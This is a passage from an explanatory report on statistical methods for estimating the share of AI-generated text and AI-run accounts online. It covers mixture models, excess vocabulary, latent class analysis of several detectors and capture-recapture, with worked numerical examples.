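The three existing tools were useless here, though single sentences are a hard test and today's commercial detectors are much better on longer passages. The BERT classifier is better than the table suggests, because the table shows the raw share it flagged. Its results at 0% and 25% imply a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a sensitivity of about 72%. Correcting for those rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula changes its estimate from 8.0% to 9.7%, as close to the truth as the mixture method's 10.5%.

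The mixture method did better than the BERT classifier on reviews from another conference, NeurIPS. When the true share was 25%, the classifier flagged 13.8% of sentences. Correcting that figure with its error rates on ICLR reviews gives only 18%, while the mixture method, also built on ICLR reviews, gave 24.1%.

### What the mixture method found

For reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the method put the share of AI-modified sentences between 6.5% and 16.9% at four AI conferences. Reviews for the Nature group's journals showed no clear rise. Light editing has little effect on the estimate, which rose by at most 0.7 percentage points when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread human reviews. When a model expanded a human outline into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI text.

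Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the method to 1.12 million papers. They estimated that by September 2024 models had modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts, 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature journals. Estimates for November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, were between 2.4% and 3.4%, so a few percentage points of each later estimate are probably false positives.

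*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similar levels outside science in late 2024: an estimated 18% for financial consumer complaints, up to 24% for corporate press releases, nearly 14% for United Nations press releases and just under 10% for small firms' job adverts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports errors below 3.3 percentage points in a check on corporate press releases from before ChatGPT. All these estimates are now two years old.

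### When the reference texts don't match

The known mixtures contained AI text from the same kind of model as the reference. In the one-word example, suppose people have switched to a newer model that uses the word in 70% of its sentences, while the reference rate is still 50%. If the true AI share is 10%, the word appears in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of sentences, and the method returns (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 15%. If the newer model uses the word no more than people do, the method returns zero.

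Liang and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they built the AI reference with GPT-3.5 and tested it on reviews by GPT-4, which gave an estimate of 14.7% for a true share of 10%. The prompts matter as well. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 35% and 18%. Each study used its own AI-generated reference texts.

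If the human reference doesn't match the texts being measured, the method can estimate a share of AI text where none exists. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, built one reference from 2020 abstracts across 13 fields and 18 country groups, and applied it to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The estimated AI share averaged 4.4%, but it was below 1% in mathematics and 17% in economics and management. It was also higher for the United States (9%) than for Russia (at most 1%). Some people already wrote more like ChatGPT than others did. Elazar and Antoniak encountered the same problem with old review papers.

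When Wu and Yao built a separate reference for each combination of country and field, the average stayed about the same, but the spread between groups fell by two-thirds. So matching the reference makes comparisons between groups fairer, but researchers still need to run the method on old text to see what it returns.

### Excess vocabulary

The excess vocabulary method needs no sample of AI-written text for reference, so researchers don't have to guess which models and prompts people used. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic with the number that earlier years would predict. For *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, they took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and calculated the share of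 each year's abstracts that contained each word.

The expected frequency for 2024 is the 2022 frequency plus twice the rise from 2021 to 2022. If the word was becoming rarer, the expected frequency is the 2022 figure. A word that appeared in 20% of abstracts in 2021 and 21% in 2022 therefore has an expected frequency of 23%. If it appears in 28% in 2024, the gap is 5 points.

That gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a model has touched. Out of 1,000 abstracts, 230 would have contained the word anyway and 280 do. If people's own use of the word followed the projection, a model added it to the 50 extra abstracts, so it touched at least 50. It may also have touched others without adding the word, or touched some that would have contained it anyway, and neither kind widens the gap.

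The largest gap for a single style word was 5.2 points, for "potential". Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave a gap of 13.4 points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

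Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. In 2021, four words related to COVID-19 had a combined gap of 6.9 points. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", and used only the style words. Nearly all the excess words were content words during the pandemic and style words in 2024.

The bound ranged from about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and reached 41% for computational papers from China. Some of this variation may reflect differences in editing rather than use. Native English speakers may be better at spotting and deleting a model's odd word choices, which would leave less for the method to detect.

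### From 13.5% to 89%

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak updated the method in August 2026 and got much higher figures. Their starting point is this equation for the share of texts that a model has touched:

AI share = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (frequency in AI-touched text − expected frequency)

This is the same formula as in the one-word example. The mixture method estimates the frequency in AI-touched text by generating samples of such text. Holzwarth and colleagues instead set it to 1, its highest possible value, which gives the lowest possible share.

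In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the new lower bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, because a third of the abstracts would have contained "these" without AI. The true share could be far higher, reaching 0.17 / 0.27, or 63%, if AI-touched abstracts contain "these" 60% of the time.

If the set of marker words is large enough, almost every text that a model helped write or edit will contain at least one, so the unknown frequency is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors and used the one that gave the highest bound. They applied this to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that by December 2025 models had helped write or edit 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.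 Their estimate for 2024 abstracts was 31%.

The 89% estimate includes any paper in which a model wrote or edited some of the text. The estimate for random 255-word passages from the full papers was only 40%. Part of the difference arises because a model has fewer chances to use a marker word in a short passage, so the bound is looser. But much of it probably comes from papers in which a model wrote or edited only some paragraphs.

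### When people's own vocabulary changes

Both methods depend on knowing how people would write today without AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) calls its excess-word figure a "conditional lower bound" because it holds only if authors haven't started imitating AI style they read elsewhere. Kobak and colleagues accept that they can't separate a model's words from words people have picked up from models, though they expect the second effect to be smaller and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people's speech has shifted towards AI vocabulary, and some that writers now avoid the best-known marker words.

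The newer estimates are more sensitive to such changes than the old gap was. In one of Holzwarth and colleagues' word sets, 83% of papers already contained a marker word in 2022, and 95% did in 2025. They estimated an AI share of 68%. If human authors had picked up enough AI vocabulary to raise the frequency expected without AI to 90%, the share would be 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. Their procedure recovered the true share to within 2 points on simulated data, but the simulation kept human word frequencies constant over time. A better reason to believe the high figures is that they roughly match surveys. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

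The words typical of AI writing also change over time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words and their variants through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It found 796 whose use surged after 2022 and 71 that rose and then fell. "Delve", the most famous marker word, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. An analyst who kept using a 2023 word list could report a fall in AI writing when only the vocabulary had changed. Liang and colleagues' study of complaints and press releases found that growth had levelled off by 2024, but they note that newer models may have become harder to detect.

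### Short posts and single accounts

Scientific abstracts suit these methods well because they are similar in length, their style changes slowly, and dated archives go back decades. Social media posts suit them less well because they are short and users pick up and drop slang quickly. Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of human posts and 5% of AI posts. If a meme raises people's own use to 1.2%, the formula gives an estimated AI share of (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 5%, even on a platform with no AI posts. Collecting more posts doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the baseline and not from chance. The mixture method would also need AI reference posts that resemble the AI posts on the platform, including those written by models told to write casually or to imitate a particular user.

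An accurate estimate for a whole platform doesn't identify which accounts post AI-generated text. If models wrote 20% of posts and all accounts were equally active, a fifth of the accounts might post only AI-generated text, or every user might rely on a chatbot for one post in five. Word frequencies also don't show whether software operates an account.

Analysts can divide a collection into groups and estimate the AI share of each. Liang and colleagues did this with ICLR reviews and estimated a share of 11.3% for those submitted in the last three days before the deadline, against 8.8% for earlier ones. The same approach could compare new accounts with old ones, or widely viewed posts with ignored ones. It doesn't work for individual accounts, since most have too few posts. Even in the one-word example, where the marker was unrealistically strong, 100 sentences were barely enough to distinguish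 an AI share of 10% from one of 30%.

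## What can several imperfect detectors show together?

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires a detector's sensitivity, which is hard to measure on real web pages. Latent class analysis avoids this problem by estimating the error rates and the prevalence together, from how often several detectors agree about the same items. "Latent" refers to each item's true status, AI-made or human, which the analyst never sees. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors often have several tests for a disease, none of them perfect.

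### Counting the unknowns

Suppose detectors A and B each judge the same 1,000 web pages. Both flag 160 pages, A alone flags 40, B alone flags 40, and neither flags the other 760. The four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three of them are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each detector. Very different answers can therefore fit the same counts:

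| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages | 250 | 158 |
| Share of AI pages that each detector flags | 80% | 100% |
| Share of human pages that each detector flags | 0% | 5% |

In explanation 1, both detectors catch 160 of the 250 AI pages (0.8 × 0.8 × 250), each catches 40 that the other misses, and both miss 10. In explanation 2, both catch all 158 AI pages, and each wrongly flags 42 of the 842 human pages, including 2 that both flag.

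Both explanations assume conditional independence, which means that among AI-generated items, and likewise among human-made ones, one detector's result does not help predict another's. For example, if A catches 80% of all AI pages, it also catches 80% of the AI pages that B misses.

A third detector can tell the explanations apart. In explanation 1, the 80 pages that only one of A and B flagged are all AI-generated, so an equally good detector C would flag 64 of them. In explanation 2, they are all human-written, and C would flag 4. Three detectors can produce eight patterns of results, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and two error rates for each detector.

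*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applies the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. At least two reported it in 76 men, or 4.5%. The latent class estimate was higher, at 5.4%, because the estimated error rates imply that at least two radiologists missed the thickening in about a fifth of affected men.

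Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a way to find such estimates by repetition:

1. Guess each man's true condition, for example from the majority opinion.
2. Calculate each radiologist's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each man has the condition, so that a reliable radiologist's opinion counts for more.
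4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the X-ray study, the second radiologist missed an estimated 36% of affected men, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two. Walter and Irwig point out that the second radiologist may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes, so that their agreement made them look better than they were and the second radiologist look worse. The data can't be used to test which explanation is true, because all seven numbers are needed to estimate the seven unknowns.

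### Two detectors in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two detectors can be enough if both are run on two populations with different prevalence. Each population gives three free numbers, and the total of six matches the six unknowns, which are four error rates and two prevalences. This works because each population's results mix the same two patterns, the one the detectors produce on AI pages and the one they produce on human pages, in different proportions. If the proportions are the same too, the second population gives the same three numbers as the first.

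Hui and Walter tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results for 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 people at a sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. Earlier researchers had measured miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3% among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

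The equations also have a second solution, which swaps the infected and healthy groups and implies that both tests are nearly always wrong. Analysts exclude it by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

The method also assumes that each detector has the same error rates in both populations, which is a problem for web pages. Sites ending in .com probably contain more AI text than those ending in .edu, but the detectors' error rates also differ between the two. On the old English-language pages that Visokay and colleagues used as a control, Open Pangram, a free relative of the commercial detector, wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages. Binoculars wrongly flagged more of the .edu pages, at 4.9% compared with 3.0% of .com pages.

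Old pages from the same sites are a better second population. They contain almost no AI text, so the detectors' sensitivity on them doesn't matter, and only the false-positive rates have to be the same on old and new pages.

Adding a third population gives nine numbers for seven unknowns, as in *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which compared two Covid tests in three groups of people. The two extra numbers can help check whether the error rates are the same in every group, but not whether the tests make the same mistakes on the same people. More groups wouldn't help with that, because each group's results would be another mix of the same two patterns, one from infected people and one from uninfected people.

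### When detectors miss the same pages

Suppose the analyst with 1,000 web pages has also run A and B on old pages and knows that neither makes false positives. That rules out explanation 2. B flagged 200 pages and A caught 160 of them, so A's sensitivity appears to be 80%. A flagged 200 pages in total, which suggests that there are 200 / 0.8 = 250 AI pages.

The calculation assumes that A does as well on the pages that B misses as on those that B catches. Now suppose that 400 of the pages are really AI-generated and each detector catches only half of them, but mostly the same half:

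| AI pages | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| A misses | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Adding the 600 human pages, which neither detector flags, produces the same counts as before: 160, 40, 40 and 760. The true prevalence is 40%, but the method still returns 25%. If the detectors' misses had been independent, they would have flagged 100 pages in common and another 100 each, and the method would have returned 40%.

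The two detectors agree on 920 of the 1,000 pages. They would have agreed on only 800 if their misses had been independent, so here agreement is higher when the estimate is worse. Averaging doesn't help either, because each detector flags 20% of pages, so the average is also 20%. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between detectors, but these two miss mostly the same pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, the company Graphite averaged detector scores to estimate how many online articles are AI-generated. How much that improved the estimate depends on how often its detectors failed on the same articles.

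Agreement rates are also hard to interpret because they change with the prevalence of AI content. Two detectors might each catch 80% of AI pages and wrongly flag 5% of human ones, with independent errors. They would agree on 79% of pages if half the pages were AI-generated, and on 90% if only 2% were. Kappa, a common statistic that adjusts for agreement by chance, would fall from 0.58 to 0.18. The detectors' error rates are the same in both cases, which is why Walter and Irwig prefer to estimate those rates directly where possible.

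Shared false positives push the estimate up instead. If a site's template makes both detectors flag the same human pages, an analyst who assumes the detectors err independently will attribute the extra overlap to AI text. Torrance (1994) studied both false positives and false negatives in medical tests and found that dependence most often led to an overestimate when the true prevalence was below 50%. The risk was greatest when prevalence was low and false positives were common. Detectors that work in similar ways are likely to have this problem. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on English exam essays by Chinese students. The detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of the essays, and one flagged nearly 98%. The researchers attributed this to the students' simpler vocabulary, because the detectors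 rely on how predictable a text is.

More detectors can help reveal dependence, but only up to a point. Four detectors give 15 free numbers for 9 unknowns, which leaves 6 to spare. But the detectors also form six pairs, and each pair's errors may be related on AI pages, human pages or both. That makes 12 further unknowns, so the analyst has to assume that some of these relationships are absent or have a simple form. With only two or three tests, the analyst has to bring in outside information about the dependence, as in *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001).

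Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that different assumptions about dependence lead to different estimates of error rates, and that the data can rarely distinguish between the assumptions. They found in a follow-up that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases largely removes the problem, according to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health. Old web pages provide known examples of human text, but for AI text an analyst would need real pages whose authors' use of AI is on record.

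### The model behind the Common Crawl estimate

Visokay and colleagues built a latent class model with extra information about error rates. They assumed that their two detectors' errors were conditionally independent, and chose detectors that work differently to make this plausible. Hui and Walter had suggested that independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. One detector, Open Pangram, is a language model that its developer trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. The other, Binoculars, uses no labelled examples and judges a text by how predictable it is.

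One study measured false positives on 30 Common Crawl archives from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in the archives and 28.5% of bilingual ones. An analyst who trusted the benchmark would have concluded that over a quarter of the bilingual pages were AI-generated. The flags clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

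Some of those flags could in principle have been early AI text, so Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged none of the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

They had no comparable source for sensitivity, so they used benchmarks of labelled AI text. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts in RAID, an English benchmark consisting mostly of output from 2023-era models. They left out a benchmark that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

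For other languages, Open Pangram's sensitivity was 36.3%. That figure comes from a single benchmark, also of 2023-era models, which doesn't cover French, Spanish or Japanese. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so many of those that Open Pangram missed were detectable. At a sensitivity of 36.3%, each AI page the detector catches represents 2.8 AI pages. At 50% it would represent 2, so the estimate for other languages depends heavily on a figure that Visokay and colleagues regard as a lower bound. Their model allows error rates to shift once after 2021, and when they fitted it to the web pages, their estimate of this sensitivity rose to roughly 55%.

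### Testing whether the errors are independent

The assumption that the detectors' errors are independent held up well on human pages. Visokay and colleagues had results from Open Pangram and Binoculars for 1.77 million English or bilingual pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of these pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation was −0.002. The errors may be slightly more related among pages of similar length, because Open Pangram does worse on long pages and Binoculars does worse on short ones. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.9% of long English-only pages and 3.7% of short ones, while Binoculars flagged 1.3% and 6.9%.

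The two detectors tended to miss the same AI texts. On RAID, both missed about 380 of the 2,891 AI texts, compared with about 220 expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses was 0.27. The correlation was 0.18 on essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, and 0.48 on a smaller set of 400 English texts. Text length didn't explain these correlations, which were about the same among texts of similar length.

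Different types of detector may miss the same texts because some AI text is harder for any detector to recognise. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared two types of detector on text from many language models. When the models were ranked by how well each type detected their output, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.40. How hard a model's output is to detect therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the detector.

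Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of the model, although it was the most accurate detector they tested, because its results on AI text were too closely correlated with Open Pangram's (0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on the texts that people had written with AI). On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. The same company developed both detectors and may have used similar data or methods. Treating them as independent would count much of the same evidence twice and make the margin of error too narrow. Pangram 4 is also priced by the word, which made it too expensive to run on 5.1 million pages.

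Another option is to keep both tests and model the dependence between them. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for two antibody tests on sheep and goats, because the tests measure the same biological process and so couldn't be assumed independent. Visokay and colleagues suggest a similar extension for AI text as future work.

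### Which way the remaining dependence pushes the estimate

Visokay and colleagues expect their estimate of prevalence to be too low because the detectors tend to miss the same AI text. In the 1,000-page example, suppose the analyst knows from a benchmark that each detector catches half of all AI pages. Assuming independent misses, the analyst expects the two together to catch three-quarters of the AI pages. They flag 240 pages, so the analyst estimates 240 / 0.75 = 320 AI pages, but there are 400. This estimate is still too low, but by less than when the analyst had to infer the sensitivities from the overlap. With the correlation of 0.27 that Visokay and colleagues measured on RAID, the detectors would together flag 273 pages and the estimate would be 364.

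The effect on the real estimate is probably smaller, because Binoculars contributes little to it. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars only on pages containing English. In benchmarks it caught between 34% and 73% of AI texts, but in recent archives it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. In the fitted model, it performs close to chance on web pages. The estimate therefore depends mainly on Open Pangram, with error rates from old pages and benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues have not calculated the size of the remaining bias.

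With only one detector, it is also hard to tell a rise in AI text from a rise in false positives. Once the period of known human text ends, either could explain why Open Pangram flags more pages. Visokay and colleagues assume that its error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant, which gives a prevalence of about 24% in August 2026. Assuming no change gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift continuously. This attributed much of the recent rise in flags to false positives and gave final prevalence estimates from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. This version fitted the pilot data about as well as the one with a single change.

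## Can capture-recapture reveal the AI accounts nobody has found?

The latent class models in the last section need a sample that includes both flagged and unflagged items. For AI accounts, an analyst often has only lists of those already caught. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two such lists to estimate how many accounts are on neither. It can't identify the missing accounts, and the estimate depends on assumptions that the analyst can't test with two lists alone.

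The method comes from ecology, where C.G. Johannes Petersen used it on plaice in the 1890s and Frederick Lincoln on ducks in 1930. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a tenth of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose a platform's staff have found 600 AI accounts (list A), outside researchers have found 400 (list B), and 60 accounts are on both. B contains 10% of the accounts on A. If it also contains 10% of all AI accounts, there are 400 / 0.10 = 4,000 of them. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the number of shared accounts and N for the total, the assumption is that m / n1 = n2 / N, which gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

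N = n1 × n2 / m = 600 × 400 / 60 = 4,000

The two lists contain 940 different accounts, so about 3,060 are on neither.

When the overlap is small, this formula tends to give slightly too high a number. Douglas Chapman's version from 1951 corrects most of that:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 601 × 401 / 61 − 1 ≈ 3,950

The estimate's variance is (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]. Its square root is 438 here, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 3,090 to 4,810. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, prefer an asymmetric interval, which runs from about 3,220 to 5,000. Losing ten matches would raise the estimate by 800, while gaining ten would lower it by only about 570. Both intervals account only for chance and assume that the method's other requirements hold.

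### What the formula assumes

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes free software for these calculations, gives four standard assumptions: the population doesn't change between the lists, nobody misidentifies its members, the lists are independent, and every member is equally likely to be caught. Using the method to count AI accounts also requires that no human accounts are on the lists.

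Basic capture-recapture assumes a closed population, in which no accounts join or leave between the two lists. Suppose there are always 4,000 AI accounts, but between January and June a third of them disappear and new ones replace them. Of the 600 accounts on a January list, 400 still exist in June. If the June list includes one AI account in ten, it has 400 accounts, of which 40 are also on the January list, and the estimate is 600 × 400 / 40 = 6,000. That is more than the 5,333 accounts that existed at some point in the half-year. The estimate is too high because some accounts left and others arrived. If accounts had only disappeared, at the same rate on and off the list, the estimate would still have been right for January.

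Statisticians have models for changing populations. *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (2026) uses official registers to estimate how many people live in a country, and allows for people who have moved abroad but still appear in some registers. AI accounts pose a similar problem when their operators abandon them or a person takes them over.

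**Correct matching.** If 10 of the 60 shared accounts changed their usernames and the analyst matches by name, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 4,800. Matching by permanent account numbers avoids this, where the platform provides them. In *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, the researchers may not have recognised some children who appeared in both counts, which would also make the estimate too high.

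The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If the researchers found some of their accounts by looking at who follows the accounts on list A, the lists will share more accounts than chance would produce. With 120 shared accounts instead of 60, the estimate falls from 4,000 to 600 × 400 / 120 = 2,000. Lists can also overlap too little. If A contains mostly English-language accounts and B mostly Portuguese ones, they might share only 20, and the estimate would rise to 12,000.

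Both kinds of dependence can occur in one study. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compared official case notifications with laboratory records. Doctors may be more likely to notify cases that a laboratory has confirmed, which increases the overlap. But the researchers lacked 3.5 months of laboratory data from one hospital, which reduces the overlap. Researchers can't test for dependence with only two lists, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. Independent lists would produce an overlap of 120 if there were 2,000 accounts, but dependent lists could produce the same overlap if there were 4,000.

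**Equal catchability.** The lists can overlap too much even if their makers never communicate. Suppose 2,000 of the 4,000 AI accounts are crude enough to find, and the other 2,000 are too careful for either team to find. A catches 30% of the crude accounts and B independently catches 20%, so the lists again have 600 and 400 accounts and share 120. The resulting estimate of 2,000 is correct for the crude accounts but leaves out all the careful ones.

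Different methods can miss the same accounts, and this is the most serious problem in applying capture-recapture to AI accounts. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) describes three ways researchers collect bots: labeling accounts by hand, sampling accounts and waiting to see which ones the platform suspends, and setting up honeypots, which are decoy accounts that attract bots. An account run by a language model that talks to a few friends and never breaks a rule would probably escape all three. However, uneven catchability does not bias the estimate if it affects only one list. If A contained only crude accounts but B caught a tenth of every kind, B would still contain a tenth of A, so the overlap would give the right total.

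The method assumes that neither list contains human accounts. Suppose a fifth of each list is human, and no human is on both. Then A has 480 AI accounts and B has 320, all 60 shared accounts are AI, and the correct estimate is 480 × 320 / 60 = 2,560. An analyst who didn't know about the human accounts would report 600 × 400 / 60 = 4,000. Ecologists have the same problem when they misread an animal's DNA and record a "ghost" animal that they can never catch again.

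Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, could measure the inflation because they had a complete list to compare with. They counted how often files in a computer-checked proof use one another's results. A text search in which 81.8% of the matches were genuine produced an estimate 1.22 times the true number, matching 1 / 0.818. When both lists contain errors, the factors multiply, so two lists that are each 80% genuine produce an estimate 1 / (0.8 × 0.8), or 1.56, times the true number.

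Errors that appear on both lists lower the estimate instead. If 30 of the 60 shared accounts were human, the true answer would be 480 × 320 / 30 = 5,120, not 4,000. The lists could share errors if both teams relied on the same bot detector. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that malicious actors use to manipulate opinion, and found no social bots among them.

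### Accounts that vanish once caught

Capture-recapture assumes that the animals caught are returned to the population, but platforms usually remove the AI accounts they catch. Suppose there are 4,000 AI accounts, and the platform removes 450 of the 600 on its list before the researchers start. The researchers then catch one in ten of the remaining 3,550 accounts, or 355, including 15 from the platform's list. The estimate is 600 × 355 / 15 = 14,200, more than three times the true number. If the platform removes all 600, the two lists have no accounts in common and the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero. Chapman's version of the formula gives about 205,000.

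Because of this, a platform's largest lists are nearly useless for capture-recapture. Facebook acted on 1.3 billion fake accounts in an average quarter, and most of them were then no longer there for anyone else to find. Removal also affects lists that outsiders make. Pew Research Center found that Twitter suspended accounts Pew's researchers suspected of being bots at higher rates than accounts they judged human. An operator who loses a few accounts may also change how the rest behave, much as animals that ecologists call "trap-shy" avoid traps after being caught once.

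A snapshot would solve the removal problem. The platform would save a copy of every account at one moment, with its posts and login records. Each team would decide which of the saved accounts were AI accounts, without seeing the other's answers. If the platform deleted an account the next day, the second team could still find it in the snapshot. The estimate would apply to that moment, and accounts that last only a few hours would rarely be included. A snapshot also doesn't make the lists independent, because the careful accounts are just as hard to recognise in a saved copy.

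### The nearest online uses

No published study appears to have used two lists to count social bots or AI-generated content. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) proposed something similar for counting the people who receive a false story. Two methods would each trace the recipients, and the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate how many both had missed. Because the methods might not be independent on a single platform, the paper suggested running them on different ones, such as Facebook and Twitter. That makes matching the lists harder, since it requires working out which accounts on the two platforms belong to the same person.

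Researchers have applied the method to phishing sites, which imitate banks and other organisations to steal passwords. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two reports of these sites over 80 days. Phishers vary their web addresses to get past filters, so two reports could list the same attack under different addresses. To allow for this, the study grouped attacks that behaved alike into scams, and also counted the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that hosted them. It estimated that the two reports had captured about 40% of the scams and 80% of the blocks. The second figure may be higher because a block that hosts several scams has several chances of being reported. Similarly, two lists might contain most of the operators of AI accounts but only a small share of the accounts.

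The closest use of capture-recapture to AI concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Their logs can lose records, and Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the overlap between incomplete records to estimate how many actions were in none of them. The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while a script shut down and restarted the programs that delivered two logs, one from the agents' side and one from the receiving server. An action could also leave a trace in the final state of the system, such as a changed customer order. Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the other. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run left no trace in either log or the final state.

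The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, mostly around times when the laptop slept or ran on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it. When Theodoro used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so they overlapped too much.

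In other experiments, Theodoro simulated the losses and found that the method could fail without any sign in the result. In one, the logs became a fifth more likely to lose actions that also left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In another, matching records by what an action did, rather than by an exact ID, reduced how often the interval contained the true number from 94.6% to 40.1%.

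Theodoro derived six conditions for using the method. Someone has to check them by examining how the system works, because the estimate can't show whether they hold. They carry over to AI accounts fairly directly:

| Condition for agent logs | Equivalent for AI accounts |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | Nobody already has a reliable count |
| Records match exactly | Both lists use permanent account numbers |
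| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch at once | Every kind of AI account can appear on both lists, and neither list gains or loses whole networks at once |
| One record is of a different kind from the others | One list might come from login records and the other from users' reports |
| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest | Accounts missing from one list are as likely as any others to be on the second |
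| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for a team catching a whole network of accounts together |

The first, second and last of these are manageable. The fifth is the independence assumption again, which nobody can check directly for AI accounts because it concerns accounts on neither list.

### Unflagged pages and unlisted accounts

The Lincoln-Petersen formula also gives the last section's estimate for 1,000 web pages and two detectors, since 200 × 200 / 160 = 250. That estimate is too low for the same reason if the detectors miss the same pages.

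However, the analyst with the web pages can see the items that neither detector flagged, as Visokay and colleagues can in their random sample. Those 760 pages are a mixture of human pages and missed AI pages, and the analyst can examine some of them more closely. An analyst with only two lists of caught accounts can use the formula to estimate that 3,060 accounts are missing from both, but has no unflagged accounts to examine.

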